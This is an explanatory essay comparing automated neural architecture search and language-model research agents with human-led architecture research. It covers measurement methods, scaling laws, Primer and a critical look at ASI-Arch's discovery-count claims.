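# The pace of automated neural architecture discovery compared with human-led research

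## What architecture discovery is and how improvement is measured

Architecture discovery is the search for better neural network designs. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. The architecture, which stays fixed during training, consists of the layers, how they connect and what each of them computes. People have invented most architectures by hand, trying ideas and keeping those that worked. Since 2016, researchers have also automated the choice of architecture. In neural architecture search (NAS), an algorithm picks an architecture from a space of options that people have defined. A research agent, which is a system built on a language model, is less restricted. It proposes experiments, writes and runs the code, and uses the results to choose the next experiment.

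### LSTM, Transformer and linear attention

Most of the recent work concerns networks that process text. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Language model architectures differ mainly in how they carry information from earlier tokens to the current position.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Older recurrent networks were bad at learning long-range connections because the error signal that drives training faded as it passed back through the steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed this with a memory cell that holds its state from step to step and with gates, small learned units that control what enters and leaves the cell.

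*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention instead of a running summary. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, and the output at each position is an average of the values at other positions, weighted by how well the query matches each key. This step can run for all positions at once, so training is fast on parallel hardware, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

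Linear attention makes computation grow in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the Transformer's matching function with a plain product of transformed queries and keys, φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ. Matrix products give the same answer in either grouping, so (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V equals φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV). The bracket on the right is a matrix of fixed size that the network can update token by token, like a recurrent network's memory. Because this fixed-size memory has to handle text of any length, designers have many choices about what to write into it, what to erase and how to read it back. That may be why agents have spent so much time on linear attention. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used sixteen agents to work on the problem,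 and *ASI-Evolve* (2026) also takes linear attention as its architecture task.

### What counts as architecture

A trained model depends on its architecture, its training data and its training recipe. Vaswani and colleagues described the Transformer's architecture in one part of their paper (six layers in each half, vectors of 512 numbers, eight attention heads per layer) and its training in another. The training data for English to German was about 4.5 million sentence pairs. The recipe includes which optimiser adjusts the parameters, how the learning rate rises and falls, and how much random dropout the network gets. The numerical settings in a recipe, such as learning rate and batch size, are called hyperparameters. Depth and width describe the network itself, so they belong with architecture, though some people also count them as hyperparameters.

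The distinction matters because a better score can come from any of these sources. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that an agent that only adjusts numerical settings offers little that older tuning software did not. Yet many agent experiments combine several kinds of change. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) includes an "Architecture Design" task in which the agent has five minutes of training per experiment and may change the architecture, the optimiser, the batch size and the learning schedule. Only the data, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the scoring code are off limits. A gain on that task is real, but attributing it to the architecture requires further tests.

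Researchers isolate the effect of architecture in two ways. Liu and colleagues gave every candidate the same data, optimiser settings and total training computation, so designs that needed more computation per token were trained on fewer tokens. Only the architecture was deliberately varied, but the shared settings may suit one design better than another. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tuned the hyperparameters separately for each design, which takes more computation. They compared the standard LSTM with eight variants, each differing in one respect, on speech, handwriting and music. After 5,400 runs, none of the eight was significantly better than the standard version.

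For agents, the most direct attempt to separate the effects of architecture changes and hyperparameter tuning is Wijaya (2026), *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*. One agent could change anything in the training script. A second, using the same language model, was instructed to leave the architecture alone and adjust only hyperparameters. Wijaya attributed the restricted agent's improvement over the starting model to tuning, and the free agent's additional improvement to architecture. On English text, architecture accounted for 81% of the improvement. On SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, tuning alone achieved 151% of the free agent's improvement, so the contribution of architecture was negative.

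A better architecture for molecules may still exist despite the negative contribution. Both agents had about 100 experiments per run, and the free agent used some of them on architectural ideas when tuning would have helped more. The split also counts as architectural any gain from retuning that only helps once the design has changed. The models were tiny, at about 8.6 million parameters, with three to five runs per condition. Even with these limits, the results show that architecture's contribution can go from most of the gain to negative when only the data changes.

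### Loss, bits per byte and accuracy

The basic measure of a language model is its loss, and lower is better. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 10 in this example.

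Loss per token can't be compared fairly between models with different tokenizers, because tokens differ in length and a longer token carries more information to predict. Bits per byte fixes this by dividing the total loss by ln 2, which converts it to bits, and then by the number of bytes of text. A loss of 3.0 per token, with tokens averaging four bytes, comes to about 1.08 bits per byte. In Wijaya's English experiments, the free agent lowered bits per byte from 1.153 to 1.123 on average, which gives an idea of how large the improvements are. These numbers are comparable only on the same text, since some kinds of text are inherently more predictable than others.

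Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a test that the model gets right. It is closer than the loss to what people want from a model, and it does not always improve when the loss does. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two linear attention designs by human researchers. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, 16.84 against 17.00, but also lower average accuracy over fourteen tests, 50.46% against 51.04%. On one test of yes/no questions, Gated DeltaNet scored 6.6 points lower.

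Searches therefore often combine several measures. Liu and colleagues took a candidate's improvements in loss, common-sense accuracy and retrieval (finding a given item in a long text), divided each by a fixed scale reflecting how much that measure varied in preliminary experiments, and averaged the results. When the search optimised loss alone, its improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests. A combined score thus seems the better target for a search, but it is poorly suited to comparing different searches because its value depends on the baseline, tests and scales chosen.

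### The training scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as training compute increases. Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that rule, training a model of 150 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, the size Liu and colleagues used for their search, takes about 1.4·10^19 FLOP.

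A training scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the two:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is never fully predictable. It depends on the data and should be the same for every model. The rest, A·C^(−a), is the reducible loss. The coefficient A sets its overall level, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a more detailed version with separate terms for parameters and data. The simpler formula in C applies when the developer divides compute optimally between the two.

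In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to small LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same web text. With E at 1.9, they obtained A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM, and A = 86.2 and a = 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The small difference in exponents means that halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times more compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times more for the LSTM. None of the models had more than 29 million parameters, so applying these curves at the scale of commercial systems is an extrapolation.

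### Compute-equivalent gain

A curve of this kind lets researchers express a change in method as an amount of compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) asked how a ten-point rise on a mathematics test compares with a ten percent fall in perplexity. They converted each into the extra training compute that would have had the same effect, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. They studied techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the definition also works for architectures.

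Suppose the old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach some level of loss, and the new method needs 5·10^19. The gain is the ratio of the two, which is 2. On a chart of loss against compute, it is the horizontal distance between the two curves at that loss. If the old method's curve flattens out above the new method's loss, the gain is undefined, because no amount of compute would get the old method to that level.

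Because these exponents are so small, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a much larger percentage change in compute. On the Transformer curve above, cutting reducible loss by 1% is equivalent to using about 11% more compute. An improvement that looks negligible in the loss can therefore be worth having, but small random variation between training runs can also look like a respectable gain.

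The gain can also vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The function is constant if the two methods have the same scaling exponent; otherwise, the improvement depends on scale. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5, which takes much more training to reach. A compute-equivalent gain therefore means little unless we know the old method and the scale of the measurement.

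The same unit can be used to measure progress across the whole field. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, due to better methods rather than better hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Because "methods" includes optimisers, training schedules and much else besides architecture, this estimate is not a rate of architectural progress.

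### Three curves with one name

In work on automated discovery, "scaling law" refers to three different curves. The oldest is the training scaling law. Each point on it is a model trained with the same method, and the curve doesn't show how that method was found or how long that took.

An improvement curve plots the best score a search has reached so far against the effort spent, measured in experiments, hours or compute. Wijaya computes the best score as the lowest bits per byte among the first k experiments, excluding those that crashed. The curve can never get worse because it records only the best score so far. Random guessing would also produce an improvement curve, so continued improvement is no evidence that the agent has learned from its results.

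A discovery count is the cumulative number of candidates that pass a fixed threshold. Xu and colleagues based the best-known claim of a scaling law for discovery on this count, which rose almost linearly with the number of experiments for their system, ASI-Arch.

The number of discoveries in a search can grow steadily while the best score improves only slightly. For example, suppose a system draws designs at random and never learns from the results, design quality follows a bell curve, and one design in twenty is good enough to count as a discovery. The system will make about 5 discoveries in 100 draws and about 50 in 1,000, and the count will keep growing linearly as long as the experiments continue. The best design, however, will improve only from about 2.5 standard deviations above the average to about 3.2. A real agent does use its earlier results and may do better than this, but linear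 growth in the count does not show whether it does.

Only the best score is suited to comparison with human research. Given a training scaling law for the old architecture, a researcher can convert the best design's loss into a compute-equivalent gain and compare it with the gains that people have made. A count of discoveries can't be converted this way. It is still unclear whether anyone can predict an improvement curve or a discovery count from the early part of a search, how the gains compare with those of human researchers, and whether progress is limited more by compute or by the difficulty of telling a better design from a lucky run.

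## What neural architecture search cost and found before language-model agents

Every neural architecture search has a search space (the set of designs it can choose from), a search strategy (which picks the next design to try) and a performance estimate (which scores each design). Estimating performance usually means training the design, which takes nearly all of the computation. In the years after 2016, researchers found ways to estimate performance with far less computation and tried many search strategies. They also found that the search space, which people wrote by hand, explained much of the searches' success.

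### Reinforcement learning and evolution

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) searched for networks that classify the images in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. The networks were convolutional, which means each layer slides small filters over its input. For each layer, the algorithm chose the filters' height, width and number from short lists, and chose which earlier layers to take input from. People chose most of the rest, including the training recipe.

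A recurrent network, the controller, wrote out each design as a sequence of choices a₁, a₂ and so on, drawing each from probabilities that depended on the choices before it. The system trained the design for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images. After every m designs, the controller's parameters θ moved in the direction

(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁…aₜ₋₁; θ) · (Rₖ − b)

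where Rₖ is the reward for design k, which rises with its accuracy, and b is a running average of earlier results. Choices that led to an above-average design became more likely, and the others less likely.

The search trained 12,800 designs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, which would halve the total.

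The search roughly matched the best human work. Its strongest design had an error rate of 4.47% with 7.1 million parameters. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the size to 37.4 million parameters and cut the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a human design, had reached 3.74% with 27.2 million parameters, and a newer DenseNet had already reached 3.46%. A DenseNet with about 7 million parameters also beat the search's design of similar size, with an error rate of 4.10%.

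The same method did better on text. It tested about 15,000 of some 6·10¹⁶ possible designs for a recurrent cell, a repeated unit such as the LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, a small text collection, the resulting model lowered perplexity to 62.4, from 66.0 for the best earlier model. Part of that margin came from size, since the new model had 54 million parameters and the earlier one 24 million. With 25 million parameters, the new cell still clearly improved on the earlier model, scoring 64.0.

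Zoph and colleagues reduced the computation needed by narrowing the search space. Their algorithm designed two small cells instead of a whole network, and copies of these cells were stacked in a layout that people had designed. The search took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, on faster chips. The team searched for the cells on CIFAR-10, then reused them on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the resulting network, NASNet, reached 82.7% accuracy. The best published human design had reached 81.5%. SENet, a human design not yet published at the time, also reached 82.7%, but it needed 42.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 23.8 billion for NASNet.

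Evolution was the main alternative to a controller. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used an algorithm that keeps a population of designs, draws a few at random, copies the best of them with a random change, and trains the copy. It then removes the oldest design. Because removal depends on age, one lucky score can't keep a design in the population for long. On the same hardware, evolution found good designs faster than reinforcement learning, especially early on. An enlarged version of its best design, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9% on ImageNet, 1.2 points above NASNet and SENet. Real and colleagues called it the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand designs. At matched size, however, it was about as accurate as the best designs from earlier searches.

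### Weight sharing and gradient-based search

All of these searches trained thousands of networks and then discarded their weights. ENAS, which Pham and colleagues published in 2018, avoided most of this waste by sharing weights among candidates. It trains one large network that contains every candidate as a part, and scores each candidate by its accuracy using the large network's weights.

DARTS searches for an architecture using gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network's weights, instead of sampling separate candidates. Wherever the design leaves a choice open, DARTS computes all the options and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions. Gradient descent adjusts these proportions as well as the weights. The options with the largest proportions at the end make up the final architecture.

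Neither method measures each design directly. A candidate that performs well with shared weights may perform worse than another once each is trained separately. DARTS also has to hold all the options in memory at once, which limits how many the search space can include.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists results for GAEA DARTS, a refined version of DARTS, on ten tasks ranging from photographs to heart recordings. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories, it took 9.5 hours on one GPU, which a single researcher could manage. That is less than a 50,000th of the earlier 22,400 GPU-days, though some of the reduction is due to better chips. But its design had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 23.4% for a standard human design from 2016 and 19.4% for the benchmark's expert design. Expert designs beat GAEA DARTS on seven of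 the ten tasks, so search no longer reliably matched specialists.

### Random sampling from the same space

A search strategy is worth its complexity only if it beats drawing designs at random. Zoph and Le had found that their controller beat random search, both in its best design and in the average of its top designs. When Zoph and colleagues repeated the comparison in the cell space, the gap was smaller. After 20 passes through the training data, the best design from reinforcement learning was a little over one percentage point more accurate than the best random one. They concluded that the space was good enough for random search to do reasonably well in it.

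In 2019, Li and Talwalkar and, separately, Yu and colleagues made this comparison with random search a test for the whole field. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) cites both papers when it describes earlier search spaces as often so heavily biased that random search performs well. Much of the credit therefore belonged to the people who had designed the search spaces.

The cell space shows how that can happen. A cell has five blocks, and each block requires choosing two inputs, two operations out of thirteen and one of two ways to combine the results. There are about 2·10¹⁸ ways to write a single cell. Zoph and colleagues had chosen the thirteen operations because they were common in successful networks, and the skeleton was already a sound design, so almost any draw gives a working network and the draws perform similarly. Even the best of 1,000 draws is not far above the average. A cleverer search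 strategy can therefore improve the result only slightly, while a better list of operations improves every draw.

Jeong and colleagues ran random search in a narrow, task-specific space and compared the results with published ones for random search in einspace, a space of networks built from fundamental operations under a grammar. They sampled 160 networks from the narrow space, while the einspace results used 1,000. On CIFARTile, where each image combines four photographs, the error was 11.3% in the narrow space and 69.1% in einspace. The errors were 0.5% and 13.0% on the Language task, and 33.5% and 38.5% on Chesseract, which involves predicting the outcome of chess games. Within the narrow space, evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks. The comparison with einspace somewhat favors the narrow space, because building that space had already taken up to 160 evaluations.

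Later work partly addressed the critique with benchmarks that provide precomputed results for every design in a space, so researchers can compare search strategies without training anything. Jeong and colleagues object that these benchmarks kept most research in a narrow setting because they use the same kind of cell space for image classification.

Search compares better with human design on Unseen NAS, a set of tasks that competition participants could not see beforehand. On each of the seven tasks that Jeong and colleagues used, the best of six conventional search methods beat ResNet-18, a general-purpose human design, with an average error of 15.0% against 26.2%. Picking the best method for each task exaggerates the advantage, but not enough to explain the gap on CIFARTile, where the error was 7.7% against 52.9%. Since random search was one of the six methods, this result supports searching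 on unfamiliar tasks more than it supports any particular search strategy.

Search strategy does matter in open-ended spaces. Evolution in einspace, starting from human designs, had an error of 37.2% on CIFARTile with half as many evaluations as random search. It is hard to say how much of that result came from evolution and how much from the starting designs. So and colleagues searched an even harder space, where 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. Their search also had to start from a human design.

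### The Evolved Transformer

The Evolved Transformer, published by So, Liang and Le in 2019, was the first well-known search for a better Transformer. It used evolution, with a population seeded with the original Transformer. *AutoTrans* (2020) lists the Evolved Transformer's score for English-to-German translation as 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 27.3 for a standard Transformer. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the evolutionary search at up to $150,000, and reports slightly better results in three of four runs from a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250.

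The search had compared designs after equal numbers of training steps, which ignores how long a step takes. When So and colleagues retested the Evolved Transformer with 110 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, it reached a perplexity of 19.37 after a million steps, against 19.82 for the original Transformer. It was therefore better by the measure the search had used, but it was also deeper, and completed only 351,000 steps in the time the original took for 525,000. Its compute-equivalent gain was 0.89, or 0.98 in a longer run, so for the same compute it was slightly worse than the design the search had started from. On a smaller test the gain was 1.23.

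### Primer: the search and the design

For Primer, So and colleagues changed how candidates were scored. Every candidate had the same amount of training time, so one with slower steps had to learn more from each step to compete. Each candidate was a program that described only the architecture and was built from basic operations such as addition, sine, maximum and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them.

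The search sought the lowest perplexity on LM1B, a text collection, after 24 hours of training on a TPUv2, a Google chip for neural networks. Candidates trained for at most seven hours, because a Transformer is already close to its 24-hour result by then. Only the better half continued past each of four checkpoints, at about 14, 41, 95 and 203 minutes. Together, these two shortcuts cut the average training time to 68 minutes and reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 21. The search tried about 25,000 candidates, used 1,146 TPUv2-days, or about 2.1·10²¹ FLOP, and ended by retraining the best 100.

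Most of the gain came from two small changes. The feed-forward block in a Transformer layer applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and Primer squares the result. In attention, Primer adds a depthwise convolution after computing each query, key and value. The convolution blends each number in these vectors with the corresponding numbers from the previous two tokens. Both changes make each training step slower, but the network needs so many fewer steps that total compute falls.

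The discovered program also contained a good deal of clutter. It multiplied certain values by −1.12, which had no effect, and shared some weights between queries and keys, which generally hurt. To learn this, So and colleagues added each change to a Transformer and removed each from Primer, in two separate codebases. They recommended Primer-EZ, a version with only the two main changes, which performs about as well as the full design. People therefore still did a fair amount of the work after the search ended.

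Squared ReLU is also close to a function people had already invented. Shazeer proposed a family of gated functions in 2020, and one of them, ReGLU, becomes squared ReLU when its two weight matrices are equal. The machine-found version is simpler and gave lower perplexity in So and colleagues' tests.

### How large the saving was

Primer's gain depends heavily on the baseline. So and colleagues tested both the original Transformer and Transformer++, which adds three improvements by human researchers: a simpler normalisation, a smoother activation function and a gate in the feed-forward block. The table gives the compute each baseline needed divided by the compute Primer needed to reach the same perplexity. Most values in the last column are one published gain divided by the other.

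| Test | Parameters | Gain over original Transformer | Gain over Transformer++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1B, code used in the search | 34M | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| LM1B, different code | 36M | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Web text, 525,000 steps | 110M | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Web text, 1 million steps | 110M | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Books, 525,000 steps | 110M | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Books, 1 million steps | 110M | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Web text, full-scale T5 set-up | 537M | 4.2 | 1.2 to 2.0 |

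The largest of these tests copied the published training set-up of T5, an earlier Google language model. The last row gives a range because the result depends on the target perplexity. Primer needed about 1.2 times less compute than Transformer++ to reach the original model's final perplexity, and two times less to reach the final perplexity of Transformer++.

The last column gives the relevant comparison with human research, because people had already found the changes in Transformer++ without this search. Most of its values lie between 1.1 and 1.5, which is a real gain but much smaller than the factor of four highlighted in the paper's abstract.

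In their largest experiment, So and colleagues trained models of 1.9 billion parameters and tested them on 27 tasks with one worked example each. The baseline was a Transformer with a common activation function, GELU. With a third of the baseline's compute, Primer did better on five tasks, worse on one and about the same on the other 21. The advantage did not extend to masked language modelling, where a network fills in missing words and the Primer changes did only about as well as Transformer++.

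### The fitted trend

So and colleagues also fitted how the saving changes with compute, which few architecture searches have done. They trained each architecture in many sizes between 23 and 385 million parameters, took the best size for each amount of compute, and fitted

ℓ = a·c^(−k)

where ℓ is the loss and c the training compute. This is the training scaling law of the previous section without the irreducible loss. With logarithmic axes it is a straight line, and the lines for the different architectures came out roughly parallel, with the same k but different a.

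Parallel lines mean that the compute-equivalent gain is constant. If the vertical distance between two lines is k·log b, then whenever the Transformer needs compute c₁ to reach some loss, Primer needs c₁/b. The compute saved is

s = c₁ − c₁/b = c₁(1 − 1/b)

which grows in proportion to c₁. With b = 2, for instance, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP saves 5·10¹⁹, and a run of 10²² saves 5·10²¹. The abstract's claim that Primer's gains increase with compute is true of the FLOP saved. The ratio stays at 2. In this respect Primer differs from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, whose advantage Gundlach and colleagues found to grow with scale.

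The ratio does grow when the model's size is fixed and training continues. The Transformer's loss then levels off, so it needs more and more extra compute to match the loss Primer reaches early. This is how the gain of 4.2 arose. The T5 set-up trains 537 million parameters on roughly a trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, compared with 100 in Liu and colleagues' search. Because anyone could inflate such a comparison by overtraining the baseline, as So and colleagues acknowledge, they copied a published set-up exactly.

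It is uncertain how far the constant ratio extends, because "roughly parallel" lines could still slowly diverge or converge. If Primer's exponent were 4% larger than the Transformer's, the lines would be hard to tell from parallel ones, yet the gain would grow by about a third with every thousandfold increase in compute. A slightly smaller exponent would shrink the gain and be just as hard to detect. Like any training scaling law, the fit also doesn't show how much better a design a longer search would have found.

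Training the 1.9-billion-parameter baseline took 2.96·10²² FLOP. The search used about 7% of that amount, and Primer saved two-thirds of it, nine times what the search used. The saving compared with Transformer++ would be smaller. The search emitted about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, by So and colleagues' estimates, and the large comparison runs that confirmed the result emitted about 38.

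### Language models that design the search space

Jeong and colleagues have since used a language model to write the search space, which had been the human part of the method. Their system, AgentNAS, first has the model propose up to 160 network designs with training recipes, and trains each briefly. The model then divides the best design into up to 20 named slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional algorithm, by default the one that found AmoebaNet, searches the combinations with another 160 evaluations. ASI-Arch, by contrast, lets its agents write new designs without a fixed search space.

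AgentNAS beat the published results, including those of expert designs, on 11 of 17 tasks. On CIFAR-100, its error was 15.5%, compared with 19.4% for the expert design and 24.0% for GAEA DARTS. It used 285 GPU-hours on this task, about 30 times as many as GAEA DARTS, though on a different type of GPU. The 17 searches cost $988 in total, including $220 for the language model.

Most of the improvement came from the language model's own designs, which beat the best published result on 10 tasks before the conventional search began. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole procedure ten times on six tasks to measure what that search added. The search reduced the average error on three of them, from 47.4% to 45.2% on Spherical (images projected onto a sphere), from 10.3% to 9.1% on CIFARTile, and from 36.6% to 34.6% on Chesseract. The average error rose slightly on the other three. The main results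 table lists an error of 38.7% for Spherical, well below the 45.2% average across the repeats, which shows how lucky a single run can be.

Because the language model chooses the recipe along with the architecture, Jeong and colleagues also tested tuning the recipe alone, spending 160 evaluations on the first working design. On CIFARTile, this cut the error from 69.6% to 57.2%, while searching over both architecture and recipe reached 11.2%. The result was similar on four other tasks. On Language, the first design already had a test error of 0.3%, and the full search ended at 0.9% because it picked the winner using validation results that poorly predicted test results.

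Weaker language models had trouble writing search spaces. Qwen3.6, an open model, produced strong first designs, but some of the alternatives it wrote for the slots were defective, and on five of six tasks the conventional search then made the result worse. None of the 17 tasks involved training a large model or generating text. Each trial was limited to one hour on a GPU with 11 GB of memory. Nearly 38% of the successful trials used at least 95% of that hour, so designs that learn slowly were at a disadvantage.

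## ASI-Arch and the claim that discoveries grow in line with compute

ASI-Arch is a group of language-model agents that rewrite the code of a linear attention network, train the new network and use the results to plan the next design. Xu and colleagues first published it in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The abstract referred to "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research", reported 106 new state-of-the-art architectures from 1,773 experiments and claimed the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery". If such a law held, twice the computation would produce twice the discoveries, and the speed of human thought would no longer limit research.

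The 2026 revision is much more modest. Its title is plainer, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Its abstract reports 105 architectures and no longer mentions a law, but the main text still reports that discoveries grew almost linearly.

### How the loop works

Every ASI-Arch design descends from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear attention network that keeps a memory matrix S of fixed size. When a token arrives with key k and value v, the network checks what the memory already returns for that key, and writes only the difference:

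S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The number β, which the network computes for each token, sets the strength of the correction. If the memory already returns v, it stays the same. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, adds a gate that lets old contents fade.

ASI-Arch divides the work among three roles that share one database. The Researcher takes one of the 50 best designs so far and the records of five earlier experiments, then writes code for a modified version of that design. A checker then looks for mistakes, especially any way the network could access the tokens it is supposed to predict. It also confirms that the amount of computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length. If the idea behind a design repeats earlier ones, the system prompts for a different idea.

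The Engineer trains the new network and stops failing runs so that an agent can revise the code before more computation is wasted. The Analyzer then receives the network's scores and training logs, along with the results of its parent and sibling designs, and compares them to infer which change caused which effect. This comparison takes less computation than the experiment it replaces, an ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure what it contributed.

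The database also holds ideas from human research. Xu and colleagues chose nearly 100 papers on linear attention and had a language model extract one to three ideas from each, with a description of the problem each idea addressed. When the Analyzer identifies a weakness in a design, the system retrieves ideas that addressed similar problems.

The system ran many copies of the loop at once. It kept the pool of parents fixed for the first 200 designs to encourage variety, then updated it after every 50 new designs.

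People set the limits of the search, though they did not list the options. The agents had to start from DeltaNet, keep its interface and stay below quadratic complexity. Within those limits, people prompted the agents to make "revolutionary" changes and suggested borrowing from thermodynamics and quantum theory. The agents mostly added gates and convolutions, and rarely used anything inspired by physics.

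### The fitness score

A fitness score decides which designs enter the pool of parents. It combines three quantities:

σ(improvement in loss), σ(improvement in benchmark accuracy), and a language model's mark out of 10

The first two compare the design with DeltaNet. Linear attention designs usually differ only slightly, so Xu and colleagues considered only differences within 10% of the baseline and passed them through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. They discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, assuming that its code leaked future tokens. A leak with a smaller effect could pass this test, so the code checker had to catch it.

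A language model gives the mark out of 10, based on the results and on the architecture's novelty, complexity and efficiency. DeltaNet is defined as a 5 and Gated DeltaNet as a 10. The model can reward an idea whose promise is hidden by noise in the benchmark results. But fitness then depends partly on the model's judgment, so average fitness can rise without the networks getting any better at predicting text.

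### From 1,773 candidates to five

Both versions of the paper describe a funnel, in which many small models lead to a few larger ones, but the later stages differ.

| Stage | July 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tried at 20 million parameters | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Passed the first filter | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Trained at 340 million parameters | about 400 | about 150 |
| Counted as state of the art | 106 | 105 |
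| Final comparison | five designs at 340 million | five designs at 1.3 billion |

The first filter was lenient. A design had to beat DeltaNet in both loss and benchmark accuracy, and 76% did. The accuracy figures came from only 500 questions per benchmark, so chance could have affected them considerably. One design on the July 2025 list, SpectralContextMixer, appears to have failed even this filter. Its loss at 20 million parameters was 5.15, against 4.57 for DeltaNet, and its accuracy was slightly lower.

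"State of the art" had a narrow meaning at the next stage. The listed designs had lower loss and higher average accuracy than Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, after training on one billion tokens. Some of the margins were very small. SpectralContextMixer's loss was 0.007 lower, and AdaptiveEntropyGateNet's average accuracy was 0.27 points higher. Gated DeltaNet was also not the strongest human design available. In the longer runs of the July 2025 version, Mamba2, another human-designed network with a fixed-size memory, had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text and higher average accuracy than Gated DeltaNet.

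Gains at the small scale often shrank at the larger one. ContentSharpRouter, one of the five finalists in 2025, had a loss 0.255 lower than Gated DeltaNet's at 20 million parameters but only 0.054 lower at 340 million. FusionFeedback-MixNormNet had one of the lowest losses at the small scale, but more than 80 of the other listed designs overtook it at the larger one.

Extra parameters may account for part of the advantage. According to the July 2025 version, most of the designs had between 400 and 600 million parameters, presumably at the settings that give DeltaNet 340 million. Xu and colleagues noted that the designs did not keep growing during the search, and they removed those with excessive parameter counts before the second stage. Steady growth therefore can't explain the later improvements, but the designs may have had a size advantage from the start.

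### Why a constant success rate gives a straight line

Suppose each new design has the same probability p of passing a fixed bar, whatever happened before. After N designs, the expected number of discoveries is

D(N) = pN

which is a straight line. For ASI-Arch, 105 discoveries in 1,773 attempts give p = 5.9%. A process with that success rate and no memory would make about 18 discoveries in its first 300 attempts, 53 in 900 and 105 by the end. The final number would vary by about 10 from one search to another, so the plot would look almost straight every time.

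As in the earlier example of random draws, the line would look the same whether or not the best design kept improving. If the agents were getting better at design, a larger share of their later attempts should pass, and the line should bend upward rather than stay straight. A natural place to look for a bend is after the first 200 designs, because the pool of parents stayed fixed until then. But the count is nearly linear from the beginning, so a large jump in the pass rate once feedback starts is unlikely.

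Still, a nearly straight line doesn't rule out learning. If the success rate had risen steadily from 3% to 9% over the search, the total would still be about 106, with about 40 discoveries at the halfway point instead of 53. The halfway count would vary by about 7 in either direction by chance, so even a tripling of the success rate could be hard to see on the plot.

It is fair to count the steady supply of discoveries as a result in itself. If a search had run out of workable variations, its count of discoveries would flatten, especially when its prompts discourage repetition. ASI-Arch had not run out after 1,773 designs, which suggests that quite a lot of different networks can beat Gated DeltaNet under these conditions.

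But every discovery only had to beat the same human design, so the hundredth did not have to beat any of the 99 before it. Human researchers normally claim the state of the art by beating the current best. Under that rule, the expected number of records in N random draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which grows roughly like the logarithm of N. For 1,773 draws, it is about 8. A search that learns could set more records than this, but most of the 105 discoveries would probably not count as records.

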